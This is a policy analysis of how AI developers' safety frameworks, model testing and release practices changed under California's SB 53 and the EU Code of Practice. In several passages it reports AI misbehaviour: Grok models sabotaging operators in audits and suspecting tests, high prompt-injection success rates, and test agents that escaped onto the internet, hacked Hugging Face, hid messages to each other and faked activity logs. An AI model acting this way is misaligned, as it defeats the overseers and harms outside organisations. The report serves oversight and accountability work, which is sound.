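The EU Code requires signatories with systemic-risk models to write a safety framework and give it to the AI Office, along with a report on the safety and security of each model. They must also keep detailed records for at least ten years and hand them over on request. These documents stay confidential, so a signatory can comply without publishing their full text.

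That leaves at least three possible reasons why Mistral has not published a framework. It may have no model with systemic risk, in which case it doesn't owe the AI Office a framework. It may have written one and given it only to the AI Office. Or it may owe one and not have written it, which would break its commitment under the Code. Outsiders can't tell which is true, and the institute's reviewers mark the missing framework F in every case. The Seoul commitments help in judging Mistral, because signatories also promised to be open with the public about how they carry them out. A confidential framework would satisfy the EU but would not fully keep that promise.

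DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have not signed the Code, but any of them with a model above the European threshold could have given the AI Office documents that no rater has seen.

xAI's June framework looks like the public half of a larger set of documents. The company mentions scenarios that list the causes and potential harms of its most significant risks, a written security goal and records of each assessment, none of which the framework includes. Its numerical limits may have moved there too. If they did, the AI Office may now know more about xAI's limits than it did in December, while the public knows less.

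Ratings based on public documents would fall if a company moved details of its framework into confidential filings. Suppose SaferAI gave a company 50% on one criterion for publishing a clear numerical threshold, and the company then moved the number into a confidential filing and left only a vague reference to it in public. SaferAI would have to lower the score to about 10%, even if the company still applied the same threshold. A law that works through confidential supervision can therefore lower the scores of the companies it supervises best.

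The defence that a framework is confidential is much weaker in the United States. SB 53 requires a covered developer to publish its framework. Companies can redact some details, but a document that only a regulator sees doesn't meet the requirement. Mistral, which probably falls outside the Californian law, could reasonably say that its framework was confidential. xAI could say the same about its European documents, but it would still have to explain its thresholds publicly under SB 53.

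### The leaders' retreat from pausing

The top-rated companies withdrew some of their strongest promises while xAI and Meta were adding detail to their frameworks. The institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened earlier pledges to stop if their models became too dangerous.

| Company | Earlier pledge | Current position |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: pause scaling or delay release whenever safety procedures fall behind | *Responsible Scaling Policy* 3.2 (29 April 2026): delay as needed, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
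| OpenAI | Earlier version: release only models rated "medium" risk or lower after safeguards | *Preparedness Framework* 2 (15 April 2025): halt work on a "critical" model until safeguards are specified, but may adjust requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | Version 1 "would" put development or release on hold; version 2 "may" | *Frontier Safety Framework* 3.1 (17 April 2026): no such pledge |
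| Meta | July 2025: stop developing a critical model; do not release a high-risk one | *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* 2 (7 April 2026): develop or release it with mitigations |

The timing of the retreat only partly matches that of the laws. OpenAI changed its framework before either law applied, and Google DeepMind had dropped its pledge in version 3.0, which METR was listing by December 2025. Anthropic and Meta changed theirs after SB 53 came into force. The changes also differ in size. OpenAI still promises to halt work on a critical model, and it says it will loosen its requirements only if the overall risk of severe harm does not rise, it acknowledges the change publicly, and its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's.

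Anthropic says it made the change because catastrophic risk depends on several developers, so applying strict measures alone could be counterproductive. If a careful company stops and a careless one catches up, the public may end up with a worse model at the frontier. This argument has some merit, but it lets each company use the others as an excuse. One reviewer said the change had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the panel warned that such conditions encourage a race to the bottom.

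The weakest developers now matter more because OpenAI's clause allows it to reconsider its own requirements after another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A single release by xAI or Mistral could trigger the clause. A law that required minimum safeguards from every developer might remove this excuse, but SB 53 does not prescribe any safeguards. It also allows a leading developer to withdraw a promise, as long as the company publishes and justifies any material change to its framework.

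### Compliance documents and the gap

Two of the leaders have separated what the law requires from what they promise voluntarily. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) introduced a *Frontier Compliance Framework* for SB 53 and other regulation, and kept the *Responsible Scaling Policy* as the company's voluntary policy. The company also welcomed SB 53 because commitments of this kind "can't be abandoned quietly later" as competition grows. By the end of April 2026, Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, though it did so publicly and explained why.

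Anthropic's compliance framework and its voluntary policy each cover things the other leaves out. According to the institute, the compliance framework covers cyberattack and harmful manipulation, which the voluntary policy omits. It defines large-scale harm with SB 53's figures, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, whereas the voluntary policy addresses far worse outcomes, such as threats to human existence. But the compliance framework applies mainly to models that Anthropic releases, and the yearly outside review of whether Anthropic has followed its procedures is in the voluntary policy. Since SB 53 penalises a company for breaking the framework it publishes under the law, Anthropic probably takes less legal risk with a promise in the voluntary policy. That may make it more willing to make promises there, but it also makes those promises easier to withdraw.

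OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* appears to serve a similar purpose to Anthropic's compliance document. It describes loss of control as an inability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model, a phrase that xAI also uses in its June framework. It then adds language from SB 53 about evading a developer's controls and about conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Like xAI's framework, it has a section called "Systemic risk analysis" that draws on literature reviews and market analyses. The laws seem to have given companies at both ends of the ratings a common outline.

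The frameworks share an outline but differ in detail. Anthropic describes two levels of dangerous capability for each of its four risks. For cyberattacks, for example, one level is meaningful help to an attacker and the other is a model carrying out complete operations by itself. xAI says it reviews "risk tiers" but does not say what they are. Anthropic also says that a Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive make the decisions, and that the board and an independent trust approve some of them.

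The Index's overall scores suggest that Meta narrowed the gap with the leading developers mainly by improving. Between Winter 2025 and Summer 2026, its distance from the average of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind shrank by about 0.26 points, of which 0.22 came from Meta's own rise and the rest from the leaders' slight fall. xAI fell further behind. On safety frameworks alone, Anthropic is still at least 0.7 points ahead of Meta and 1.4 ahead of xAI.

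The strongest commitments to pause, however, have weakened. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause unilaterally if its safety procedures fell behind, and in early 2025 xAI had only a draft framework that did not apply to its existing models. Now Anthropic's promise depends on its lead over competitors, Meta has dropped its promise, and xAI says it will go ahead only if it considers the risk acceptable. Anthropic has explained its conditions far better than xAI has, but neither company has committed to stop at a point that an outsider could identify in advance.

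## Whether they tested their models and reported the results

In a framework, a company only promises to test its models. The evidence that it did is mostly in the model cards it publishes with its releases. Judging by these cards, Meta now tests far more than it did before the laws, and xAI publishes about as much as it did in late 2025. Mistral, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have published almost nothing on dangerous capabilities, before the laws or since.

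### What counts as a reported test

A result counts here if the company ran a dangerous-capability evaluation before release, described it well enough for an outsider to judge, and published it by release day, when SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a summary of its risk assessments. SB 53 doesn't specify which tests to run, and a company that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. The EU Code is stricter. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, signatories must use state-of-the-art tests and bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is demonstrably as safe as another or they cannot find any evaluators after reasonable efforts.

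Many of the numbers in model cards come from refusal tests, which measure whether a model will help with something dangerous, rather than capability tests, which measure whether it can. The difference matters most for open-weight models, because a user can train away the refusals without removing the model's dangerous knowledge.

To find out what a model can do, testers have to draw out its best performance, which specialists call elicitation. They use a version that doesn't refuse requests, give it tools and let it try many times. Suppose a model solves a hacking challenge in one attempt out of ten. A company that tested it once would probably report that it failed, but an attacker who let it try 30 times would have a 96% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9³⁰), if the attempts are independent.

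Even when a company describes a result well, it may have run a new test, published one it had already been running for years, or picked a test mainly to fill in a form. A new test can reveal a danger that the company would otherwise have missed. Publishing an old one lets outsiders criticise it, but the act of publishing gives the company no new information. The best clues to which happened are the age of the tools used, what the company said earlier, and whether a bad result had any consequences.

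| Model | Card or report | Dangerous capabilities tested | Methods for drawing out full ability | Outside testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI Grok 4 (July 2025) | Between 8 and 42 days after release | Biology, chemistry, cyber, persuasion | Safeguards removed; tools for hacking tests | Unnamed, for cyber |
| xAI Grok 4.1 (November 2025) | Same day | Biology, chemistry, cyber | Safeguards removed | None mentioned |
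| xAI Grok 4.20 (2026) | 7 April 2026, with the model already public | Biology, chemistry, cyber, persuasion; also a sabotage audit | Safeguards removed | Unnamed, for refusals and deception |
| xAI Grok 4.5 (2026) | 14 July 2026, with the model already available | Biology, chemistry, cyber, AI research | Safeguards off for one hacking test, on for some biology and chemistry tests | No safety tester named |
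| Meta Llama 4 (April 2025) | Same day | Biology, chemistry, cyber, without scores | Barely described | None named |
| Meta Muse Spark (April 2026) | Within eight weeks | Biology, chemistry, cyber, AI research, loss of control | Version without refusals; tools; up to 30 attempts | Eight named |
| Mistral Large 3 (December 2025) | No risk tests found | None | None | None mentioned |
| DeepSeek V4 (April 2026) | No risk tests found | None | None | None mentioned |
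| Z.ai GLM-5 (February 2026) | Technical report | One cyber benchmark, presented as performance | None | None commissioned |
| Alibaba Qwen 3.5 Max (2026) | No risk tests found | None | None | None mentioned |

### xAI before SB 53

xAI released Grok 4 on the night of 9 July 2025, according to Willison (2025), in *Grok 4*. Eight days later there was still no model card. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported that the company claimed to have evaluated the model internally but had given no details. The details came in xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), last updated on 20 August, 42 days after release and on the same day that the company finished its first framework.

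With its safeguards removed, Grok 4 scored 60% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, on which human experts scored 22%. It also beat the experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, by 47% to 38%. xAI reported that it had put filters on its products to block help with biological and chemical weapons. The company judged the model less capable at hacking than a human professional, citing tests by an outside party that it didn't name. It didn't test for radiological or nuclear weapons, because governments restrict the relevant information and monitor the materials. It also reported no test of whether the model could do AI research and development.

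The August card may have disclosed tests that xAI ran before release, or xAI may have run some of them in the six weeks afterwards. Its earlier claim about internal evaluations suggests the tests came before release, but xAI didn't date them. If it ran the biology tests late, customers had access for weeks to a model whose expert-level virology skills nobody at the company had measured. The biology results were probably more than a formality, because xAI tied its filters to them.

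The delay then disappeared. xAI dated its next two cards to the days it released the models, 19 September for Grok 4 Fast and 17 November for Grok 4.1. It said in the *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) that it had evaluated the model before release. So xAI was publishing cards on release day before SB 53 required it to, although the European duties had already begun.

### xAI after SB 53

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) is dated 7 April, three months after SB 53 took effect. The company noted that the model was already publicly available, which is consistent with publication on release day or at any time after it. The tests of biology, chemistry and hacking are much the same as those the Future of Life Institute lists for Grok 4.1, so SB 53 did not visibly widen them.

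The one clearly new test is an automated alignment audit. A program puts Grok in invented situations that tempt it to misbehave, for example by sabotaging its operator, and counts how often it does. Grok 4.20 acted against xAI in 4% of the relevant cases, compared with 12% for both Grok 4 and Grok 4.1. In 9% of cases, Grok 4.20 said it suspected a test, and xAI admits that the model may have had suspicions it didn't voice. xAI built the program from Petri 2.0, an auditing tool published in 2026, so it cannot have withheld these results since Grok 4.

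xAI also says that it gave outside evaluators an early version of the model to test its refusals and look for deception and scheming. It names none of them and reports none of their findings. That tells readers that outsiders were involved, as SB 53 requires, but almost nothing about the extent.

The Grok 4.20 card is also hard to compare with the older ones, in ways that tend to flatter the new model:

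- **Prompt injection.** In this attack, someone hides instructions in material that the model reads while working. xAI reports that the attacks succeeded 33% of the time against Grok 4.20. The figure was 2% for Grok 4 and, according to xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), at most 5% for Grok 4.1. xAI prints earlier models' scores next to the new ones in the other three tables of results but not in this one, and writes that its training has greatly improved robustness.
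- **Restricted biology and chemistry.** Under the December framework, a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions. xAI gave a failure rate for its biology filter in the Grok 4.1 card. For Grok 4.20 it says only that the filter refuses "almost all" direct requests, so a reader can't check the limit that the company had published just over three months earlier.
- **Virology.** Grok 4 scored 60% in its own card and 55% in the Grok 4.20 card, on a test with the same name. xAI doesn't explain the difference. The original test used only text questions, so the later one may have included images.

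Publishing the 33% is to xAI's credit. A company that only wanted to look good would have left it out.

xAI's argument about hacking is weaker. Grok 4.20 solved 53% of the challenges in Cybench, a standard set of hacking exercises, up from 43% for Grok 4. xAI concludes that this doesn't substantially increase the risk because other companies' models do better. The argument is reasonable for one release, since an attacker could already use a stronger model. But every company except the leader can make it every time, and the absolute level of danger keeps rising. xAI also doesn't say how many attempts the model had at each challenge, so the 53% could be well below what a determined attacker would get.

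xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (14 July 2026) reports a test of AI research, the first in these cards. The test uses 29 tasks from the work of xAI's own engineers, such as debugging training runs and checking training data. xAI must have run at least part of it recently, because the comparison includes GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI previewed only on 26 June. The test seems to be new to the public and may be useful, but it is a product benchmark, not a safety test. xAI treats a higher score as better and names no score that would worry it. It writes that the card's primary purpose is to detail the model's capabilities, so that people know where the model is most useful.

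The most plausible reading of the biology section is that xAI wrote it as a formality. It calls several tests "safety-threshold evaluations" and describes the model's knowledge as "sub-threshold", but the framework that took effect two weeks earlier contains no thresholds. Grok 4.5 scored 65.5% on the virology test, about three times the expert score that xAI had quoted a year before. xAI ran the weapons-knowledge questions with the normal safeguards on, though it had turned them off for earlier cards. That probably made little difference to these multiple-choice questions, since the biology score matches Grok 4.20's at 91%, but it is the wrong way to measure what a model can do. The card includes no sabotage audit or persuasion test, although the June framework had made loss of control and large-scale manipulation two of its four main risks. xAI may have reported such tests privately to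 the EU's AI Office.

The card's first version also had a misleading comparison. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known software vulnerabilities, Grok 4.5 came first with 80.4% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.0%. xAI had tested its own model without safeguards, while Opus had refused every task, as a footnote explained. Six days later xAI replaced the zero with 78.1%, a figure from Anthropic's own testing, and added two models that beat Grok. The revision seems to have introduced another mistake. It lists 40.7% for Opus and 38.4% for Grok on a web-search test, identical to their scores on an unrelated machine-learning test, while the first version had both at about 85% on web search. None of this affects a release decision, but it suggests that nobody independent had checked the numbers.

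xAI has since published a card for Grok 4.6 as well, so the practice of publishing one has lasted, whatever its quality.

### What the panel graded at xAI

The Summer 2026 Index gave xAI a D− for risk assessment. One reviewer wrote of "gaping holes", including the lack of any data on AI research, and the reviewers also criticised weak elicitation. However, they graded Grok 4.1, a model from November 2025. The Grok 4.20 card had been out for eight weeks when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence, and the Grok 4.5 card came out six weeks after that cutoff.

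The institute had also used an old version of xAI's framework, so neither of the two grades closest to the laws covers anything the company published while SB 53 was in force. The Grok 4.20 card might have scored a little higher for its sabotage audit and its mention of outside evaluators, but it would still have had no data on AI research. The Grok 4.5 card has that data but is vaguer on most other points. The next edition should show how much the reviewers value the data.

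### Meta

Meta published a model card for Llama 4 the day it released the model in April 2025. Meta said that experts had designed tests of whether Llama 4 could help with chemical and biological weapons, and that the company had built challenges to see whether the model could automate cyberattacks. It concluded that Llama 4 was not plausibly capable of enabling a cyber catastrophe. The card included no scores, so readers had to rely on Meta's account.

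Muse Spark came out a year later, on 8 April 2026, one day after Meta's new framework. The company's *Safety & Preparedness Report* on the model was public by 3 June, but it's unclear whether it came out on release day, as SB 53 would require if the law covers the model. The Future of Life Institute's summary of the report shows how much had changed:

- **Biology and chemistry.** Without safeguards, Muse Spark met Meta's threshold for "high risk", because the company could not rule out that it would substantially help someone acquire or release a harmful agent. Meta judged that its safeguards reduced the risk to "moderate or lower" and released the model. It ran the most sensitive tests on isolated computers without outside tools, and says that the results are therefore a lower bound.
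- **Cyber.** Meta rated the risk moderate. Testers gave the model a full set of hacking tools, up to 30 attempts per challenge and up to 100 guesses at the answer.
- **Loss of control.** Meta tested whether the model could speed up AI research, sabotage it or copy itself out of the company's control, and whether its reasoning was reliable enough to monitor. It rated the risk moderate or lower, mainly because the model couldn't sustain long, creative research.

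Meta named eight outside organisations that tested its model, including Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models, and the cybersecurity firm Irregular. Some had access to a version with its refusals removed. The testers finished before Meta began using the model widely inside the company. OpenAI's outside testers finished only after GPT-5.5 was in wide internal use, so on this point Meta, from the bottom group, did better than OpenAI, one of the leaders.

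The list of eight named evaluators is limited evidence of independent testing. Four of them worked on biosecurity, where they helped model threats, design the tests and interpret the results, so they were partly Meta's collaborators rather than its examiners. The Future of Life Institute could not establish whether any of the eight had financial ties to Meta beyond this work or could publish freely. Readers have Apollo's findings through Meta's summary. Meta also did not report any test for manipulation.

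Meta's grade for risk assessment rose from D to D+, and the panel said the company had done more internal and external testing. The increase looks too small for the change in the evidence. On the institute's scale, a D means fragmented tests, weak elicitation and no external review, and a C means partial tests with a little external input. Muse Spark's report fits the C better. The reviewers may have given more weight to what is still missing, such as an independent check of Meta's own evaluations. But none of the nine companies has such a check, and none ran a human uplift trial on its graded model. Such a trial compares how well volunteers do a dangerous task with and without the model's help.

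The evidence on bug bounties is unclear. The institute's list of Meta's progress includes bounties that cover catastrophic risks, but according to its evidence sheet, the programme for Meta AI accepts only privacy and security problems, such as extracting training data.

New testing is the best explanation for Muse Spark. Loss of control was not in Meta's old framework, so the company had little reason to test for it before. Meta may already have been doing some of the biology and cyber testing and only now described it in detail, since it claimed to have run such tests on Llama 4. Form-filling doesn't explain why Meta rated its own model high risk, although the final rating, after safeguards, was the one it needed for release.

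### Mistral, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba

The Future of Life Institute searched these companies' documents for tests of five risks: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI research, scheming, and manipulation. It found none for Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek V4 or Qwen 3.5 Max. All four companies got an F, and the panel wrote that they offered "little to no substance to assess".

Z.ai published one relevant result, GLM-5's score of 43.2% on CyberGym, the test that xAI used for Grok 4.5. The institute didn't count it as risk assessment, because Z.ai presented the score as evidence of how good the model is. Mistral likewise advertised Large 4's 82% on a cybersecurity test as the best of any model. A rating that ignores such results loses some information, since 43.2% on known vulnerabilities measures the same ability whatever the company's reason for publishing it. But nothing suggests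 that either company used its score to decide on safeguards, so the scores are little evidence of the developers' caution.

Z.ai also provided the clearest evidence of a decline. It told the Future of Life Institute in the survey that it had commissioned no outside testing of GLM-5 before release. Half a year earlier, reviewers had praised it for letting outside evaluators publish their findings. Stricter reviewing may fully explain the falls in DeepSeek's and Alibaba's grades, but it doesn't fully explain Z.ai's fall from D+ to F.

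The other companies had reported little testing to begin with. Alibaba's technical report on Qwen 3 and Mistral's announcement of Medium 3, both from May 2025, gave performance results but no tests of dangerous capabilities. DeepSeek published safety tests of its R1 model in September 2025, eight months after release, in a *Nature* paper whose peer reviewers had asked for more information. The tests measured how often R1 gave harmful answers, not whether it had dangerous capabilities. The institute found no comparable tests of risk for V4, the flagship model DeepSeek released seven months after the paper.

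These companies may be testing in private, for themselves or for a regulator. So little has been published that there is no new result to explain, and the public evidence doesn't show whether a company is testing privately or not at all.

### Tests by governments and other outsiders

Outsiders have partly filled this gap. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published tests of three DeepSeek models. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models CAISI tested. When working as an agent, it was 12 times as likely as the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert it from its task. CAISI isn't a neutral party when it compares Chinese models with American ones, but its tests are more informative than anything DeepSeek had published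 on the subject.

CAISI's results still don't show that DeepSeek changed anything. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the tests itself, without needing DeepSeek's cooperation or consent, months after release and too late to affect it. If CAISI tested each new DeepSeek model, the results would show whether the models were getting safer, but not whether the company had started testing them. A rater who credited DeepSeek with CAISI's work would be rewarding the company for publishing its weights.

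Outside work on transparency can mislead in the same way, because Stanford CRFM (2025), not the developers, wrote the transparency reports on DeepSeek-R1, Qwen 3, Mistral Medium 3 and Grok 3.

Government tests do count as evidence about a developer's conduct when the developer has to give the testers access. Anthropic gave the UK's AI Security Institute an unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.7, including its full reasoning, and OpenAI gave early access to both the British institute and CAISI, according to the Future of Life Institute. None of the eight testers Meta named is a government body, and xAI doesn't name its testers. If either company began giving a government institute access before release, that would be a change in the company's conduct that the institute could confirm.

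## Whether they changed how they release and run models

A company changes its practice when it makes a decision it would otherwise have made differently, such as delaying a release, limiting who can use a model, adding a safeguard, staffing a safety team, or setting up a reporting channel that employees use. A new framework or a published test score isn't enough, because the company may have sold the same model to the same customers on the same day anyway. Anthropic, the top-rated company, is a clear example of a changed practice. Its Mythos model found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities, and the Future of Life Institute counts it among the models that companies judged too dangerous to release without tight restrictions.

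Among the six weakest developers, only two decisions come close to a change in how they release or run models: Meta's delay of a Muse model and xAI's block on certain images. There may be others, since a company can cancel a dangerous model without announcing it. Outsiders therefore see every careless release but only some of the careful decisions.

### xAI

In January 2026, the month SB 53 took effect, users were making sexualised images of real people with Grok without their consent. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, opened an investigation. On 16 January he demanded that xAI stop the creation and distribution of such images, including sexual images of children, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026). A month later, Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*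 (2026) reported that regulators in other countries were investigating too. In the copy of that story in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, xAI said it blocked users from generating the images where they are illegal.

If the block works, it is a new safeguard and counts as a change of practice. xAI says it applies only where the images are illegal, so users elsewhere could presumably still make them. That suggests xAI responds to laws that prohibit a particular output, which SB 53 doesn't do.

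The episode is evidence of how xAI prepares a release, because sexual images of real people are among the most predictable abuses of an image generator. It is weak evidence about the company's safeguards against biological or chemical weapons, for which xAI reported separate filters.

The Future of Life Institute found no evidence that xAI has a meaningful safety team or does ongoing work on existential safety. xAI does have staff who run the tests in its model cards and build its filters, but the institute found no sign of a group with the authority to delay a release. xAI didn't answer the institute's survey, where it could have described such a group.

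A team like that would also need a rule to apply, and the institute found that xAI has no procedure tying a crossed threshold to a release decision. The closest thing to a public test is Grok 4.20, which hidden instructions took over far more often than they did Grok 4. xAI's framework set no limit for this kind of attack, so the company broke no promise, but it gave no reason for going ahead despite the much worse result.

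xAI's documents are a poor guide to its attitude. On 29 December 2025 the company sued Bonta to block AB 2013, the Californian law on training data, which it called a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The framework that xAI dated the next day includes a disclosure under that same law. The company will evidently publish what a law requires while asking a court to strike the law down.

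### Meta

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in September 2026 that the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). This is the best evidence of changed conduct at any of the six companies, because a delay costs money and gives rivals time to catch up. However, Zuckerberg mentioned it while suggesting that the industry did not need to slow down together, and an example of self-restraint helped his argument. Companies also delay models for ordinary reasons, such as disappointing performance. We would need to know which finding caused the delay and what Meta changed before release to count it with confidence. Meta promises in its framework a preparedness report with the reasons for each frontier release, so the report on the delayed model should contain this information.

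In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had escaped onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Meta and Anthropic disclosed similar breakouts days later, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that these models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' working systems. The breakout suggests a weakness in how Meta contains the models it tests, though Meta deserves credit for disclosing it when SB 53 did not require that. If the Muse delay came after the breakout, the breakout is a more obvious reason for it than either law.

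The institute's evidence on whether Meta has a bug bounty that covers catastrophic risks is contradictory. Such a bounty would be a safeguard because it would pay outsiders to find failures that the company missed. But Meta deserves little credit for one until it pays somebody for a finding, such as a way to get weapons advice out of Muse Spark.

The institute rated Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable but found that the company undermined it by suppressing dissent, including through "active enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement", a contract in which somebody promises not to criticise the company. SB 53 offers limited help because it protects employees who report catastrophic risks, and much of what a former employee might criticise, such as the treatment of children on Meta's platforms, is not a catastrophic risk.

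Late amendments also removed contractors from the bill's protection, according to a California State Assembly analysis, although AI companies use outsiders for some of their most sensitive testing. Winshell (2025) criticised the narrowing in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. "Illusion" is too strong for a safety researcher on Meta's staff who reports a biological risk and does gain legal protection. But someone who has seen the company pursue a critic over one subject may fear that its lawyers will pursue them over another.

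Meta used to ban military uses of its models. Between 2024 and 2026 it dropped the ban and began to seek defence partnerships. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind did the same, and xAI and Mistral were also seeking such partnerships. SB 53 has no rule on military use, but Meta's reversal shows that a company can rewrite its terms of release within two years when it has a commercial or political reason to.

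### Mistral and the Chinese companies

Mistral launched Large 4, which it advertised for its cybersecurity skill, two months after the European Commission gained the power to fine. It did not announce a period of limited access for defenders, the obvious precaution for such a model.

Mistral defends open release on principle, telling Axios that "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else" is also a risk. This is a serious argument because anyone can examine an open model, but they can do so only after it is published. Mistral could address this by giving outside testers the weights a few weeks early, which would leave its models nearly as open. The institute also found that Mistral's leaders consistently play down frontier risk and sometimes dismiss it, so there is little reason to think the company has become more cautious without saying so.

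The institute lists recent progress for Z.ai and Alibaba, and none for DeepSeek. It credits Z.ai with some infrastructure for responding to incidents, some protection against threats from models in internal use, and safety research built into its products. Alibaba has one safety team for its Qwen models and another for security across the company. These practices are relevant, but the institute doesn't say when they began. Alibaba's security team may be older than any AI law, in which case it isn't a change the laws could have caused.

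None of the three Chinese companies has published a whistleblower policy, though employees may have internal channels that outsiders don't know about. The companies may have changed or delayed models after the security assessments that Chinese regulators require before launch, but a foreign rater would see only the released version.

### Whether a published framework binds its author

SB 53 forbids companies from breaking their own frameworks. The first public dispute over whether a company had done so involved OpenAI, but the outcome matters more for companies with weaker frameworks.

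In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. In that framework OpenAI promises not to release a "high" model without safeguards that reduce the risk, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that the company trained GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse clearly malicious requests and set up monitors that send suspicious traffic to an older, less capable model.

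The Midas Project, the watchdog group that had caught xAI missing its deadline, said these were only half of what the framework required. The other half covered the model's behavior. Nolan (2026) explains in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI had promised safeguards against a model rated "high" deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before release.

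The Midas Project read the framework as requiring these safeguards whenever a model is "high" in cybersecurity. OpenAI said they are necessary only when high cybersecurity capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It conceded that its wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the point in the safety report published with GPT-5.3-Codex. It also said the model had shown no such autonomy in proxy tests, and that OpenAI's internal safety advisers agreed.

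Critics disagreed. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the text did not look ambiguous to him, though Encode sponsored SB 53 and so he had an interest in a strict reading. The Midas Project added that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model had already topped global rankings for completing tasks autonomously, and that the company should have clarified any ambiguity in its rules before the release.

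OpenAI's position is also inconsistent, because the company handled uncertainty more cautiously in cybersecurity than in autonomy. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* says that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached the "high" level in cybersecurity but applied the cyber safeguards anyway. OpenAI also had no definitive way of measuring long-range autonomy, but there it took the uncertainty to mean it could leave out the other safeguards.

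The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. Bonta sued OpenAI nine months later, but over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents.

The case suggests that a framework constrains a company that plainly contradicts it much more than one that reinterprets it. A company that skips a test it promised has little defence in court, but it does have one if it can find a second meaning in its own wording. An amendment to SB 53 makes that defence easier by exempting misleading statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the floor in SB 53 very low. He summarised it as requiring a company to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it".

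OpenAI was open to the accusation only because it had written down a category, a trigger and a set of safeguards. xAI's framework of June 2026 is vaguer, so a group like the Midas Project could hardly accuse the company of breaking it. Meta's framework is in between. It defines risk levels, but Meta decides whether its safeguards have lowered a model's risk from "high" to "moderate", as it did with Muse Spark. A challenger would have to show that Meta's judgement was dishonest, which is much harder than showing that Meta had skipped a step.

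### What regulators have done

California's attorney general has acted against AI companies several times since SB 53 took effect, and the European regulator has started asking questions.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Company | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 January | Cease-and-desist letter, California | xAI | State laws on sexual images |
| August | Formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack, California | OpenAI | California law |
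| August | First formal requests for information, EU AI Office | Not named | EU AI Act |
| 29 September | Subpoena, California | OpenAI | Same investigation |
| 16 November | Lawsuit, California | OpenAI | Unfair competition law and public nuisance |

Bonta told Reuters in February that he was building an AI oversight programme with more in-house expertise. When he subpoenaed OpenAI, his office said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California's laws (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026).

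The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with exploitable flaws and missed signs that its agents had escaped. It also accuses the company of failing to follow its own internal policies and of withholding information from investigators. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found. No court has ruled on the allegations.

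Neither of the two claims named on the complaint's first page is under SB 53, and the penalties also come from other laws. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* puts them at $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, so 400 violations by one defendant would equal a single maximum penalty under SB 53. A breach of SB 53 could still matter in the case, because the unfair competition law covers any unlawful business practice.

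One reason for relying on older laws may be that the state had already said SB 53 did not require the attack to be reported. Jonathan Snow, of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told lawmakers on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. The agents had concealed messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs, but the reporting duty covers deceptive behaviour only outside an evaluation. The legislature had also narrowed some other categories of incident to those that cause actual harm. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, says that the stronger bill the governor vetoed in 2024 would have covered the attack. OpenAI, which opposed that bill, has asked the state to toughen SB 53.

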